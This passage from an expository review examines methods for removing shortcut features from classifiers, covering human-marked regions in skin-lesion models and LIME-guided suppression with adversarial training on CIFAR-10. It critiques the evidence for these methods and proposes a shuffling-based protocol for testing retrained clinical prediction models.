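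In the skin-lesion results, accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch rose from 55.9% to 69.6% with both methods, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 70.4%. The ordinary network may have recognised some cancers only by the absence of a patch, so removing the shortcut could have lost those correct answers. A hospital would still miss more cancers with this model, and would need better evidence from the lesion itself before using it.

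This approach depends on people knowing what is irrelevant. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that marking regions is laborious, though software can sometimes do it when the same shortcut appears repeatedly. For a clinical indicator, one decision could cover every patient, but doctors might disagree on that decision.

### Letting an explanation choose what to suppress

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, replace the human marks with LIME. This attribution method hides random parts of an input, records how the network's output changes, and fits a linear model whose coefficients become the scores. Training then repeats four steps:

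1. Compute LIME scores for the current network.
2. Flag a feature if its score is high but a separate ResNet-50 doesn't support it, if its gradient is steep, or if its score varies a lot under small changes.
3. Mask the flagged features and penalise their gradients.
4. Retrain the network, including on adversarial examples, and return to step 1.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.01 rose from 44.1% to 71.4%. The method includes adversarial training, which could produce such a gain by itself, and Wang and colleagues report no comparison with adversarial training alone, so the result doesn't show that LIME chose the right features. The largest budget they tested was 0.03, close to the usual 8/255.

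Using the ResNet-50 to decide which features are relevant is circular, because it is also a trained network and may use the same shortcuts, or the non-robust patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. In a hospital, a reference model that had learned from a leaking oxygen indicator would lead us to keep it, while one that had missed a rare but useful indicator would lead us to suppress it. Steep gradients don't reliably identify unwanted features either, since a correct model should respond sharply to some changes.

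Progress is hard to judge when the same explanation guides the training and measures its success. If adversarial training makes LIME scores sparser, as Bhusal and colleagues note it commonly does with saliency maps, fewer features will exceed a fixed threshold after each round, even if the network still uses the ones that fall below it. The gradient penalty could also lead the network to depend on a feature through a step function, which the penalty would mostly miss because the gradient is zero away from the step.

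The accompanying robustness bound has a related gap because it leaves out the gradients of flagged features, on the grounds that training has made them small. But if 1,000 flagged features each have a gradient of 0.01, an ℓ∞ attack can change all of them at once, with the same effect as changing one feature with a gradient of 10.

People could still use LIME to find features to investigate. They would then decide whether each one should matter and run a removal test to check whether the network had stopped using it. The SHAP-based budgets of Erdemir and colleagues need the same check.

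### Testing the retrained model

To find out whether training removed only the unwanted dependence, engineers could compare several ordinary networks with several retrained ones:

1. **Match the accuracy.** Compare networks with about the same AUROC, for example by stopping the ordinary training earlier. Adjust the predictions so that both groups have a similar spread, because a network with less extreme predictions will seem to depend less on everything.
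2. **Remove features singly and in groups.** Shuffle each indicator among the test patients, then shuffle related indicators together, such as those for the four liver tests. Taking a whole group from the same donor patient keeps its values consistent with each other.
3. **Flip whole inputs.** Change each indicator together with its measurement, as a new testing policy would, and repeat this for groups of tests that doctors order together.
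4. **Test pairs with different correct answers.** Use pairs of records that doctors agree should get clearly different predictions. Where doctors can't agree, simulated patients with a known rule can help.
5. **Vary the training.** Repeat the comparison at several perturbation budgets, including zero, and with indicators coded as 0/1 and standardised.

Suppose shuffling all the indicators changes an ordinary network's predictions by 4 percentage points on average, and its predictions for the pairs in step 4 differ by 20 points. If the retrained network's figures are 1 and 19, training has removed most of the unwanted dependence and kept the response that matters. If they are 1 and 5, the network has become less responsive to almost everything, so its low reliance on the indicators doesn't show that training succeeded. If shuffling inputs one at a time has little effect but shuffling them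 in groups still changes the predictions by 4 points, the network still relies on missingness and gets that information from several redundant inputs.
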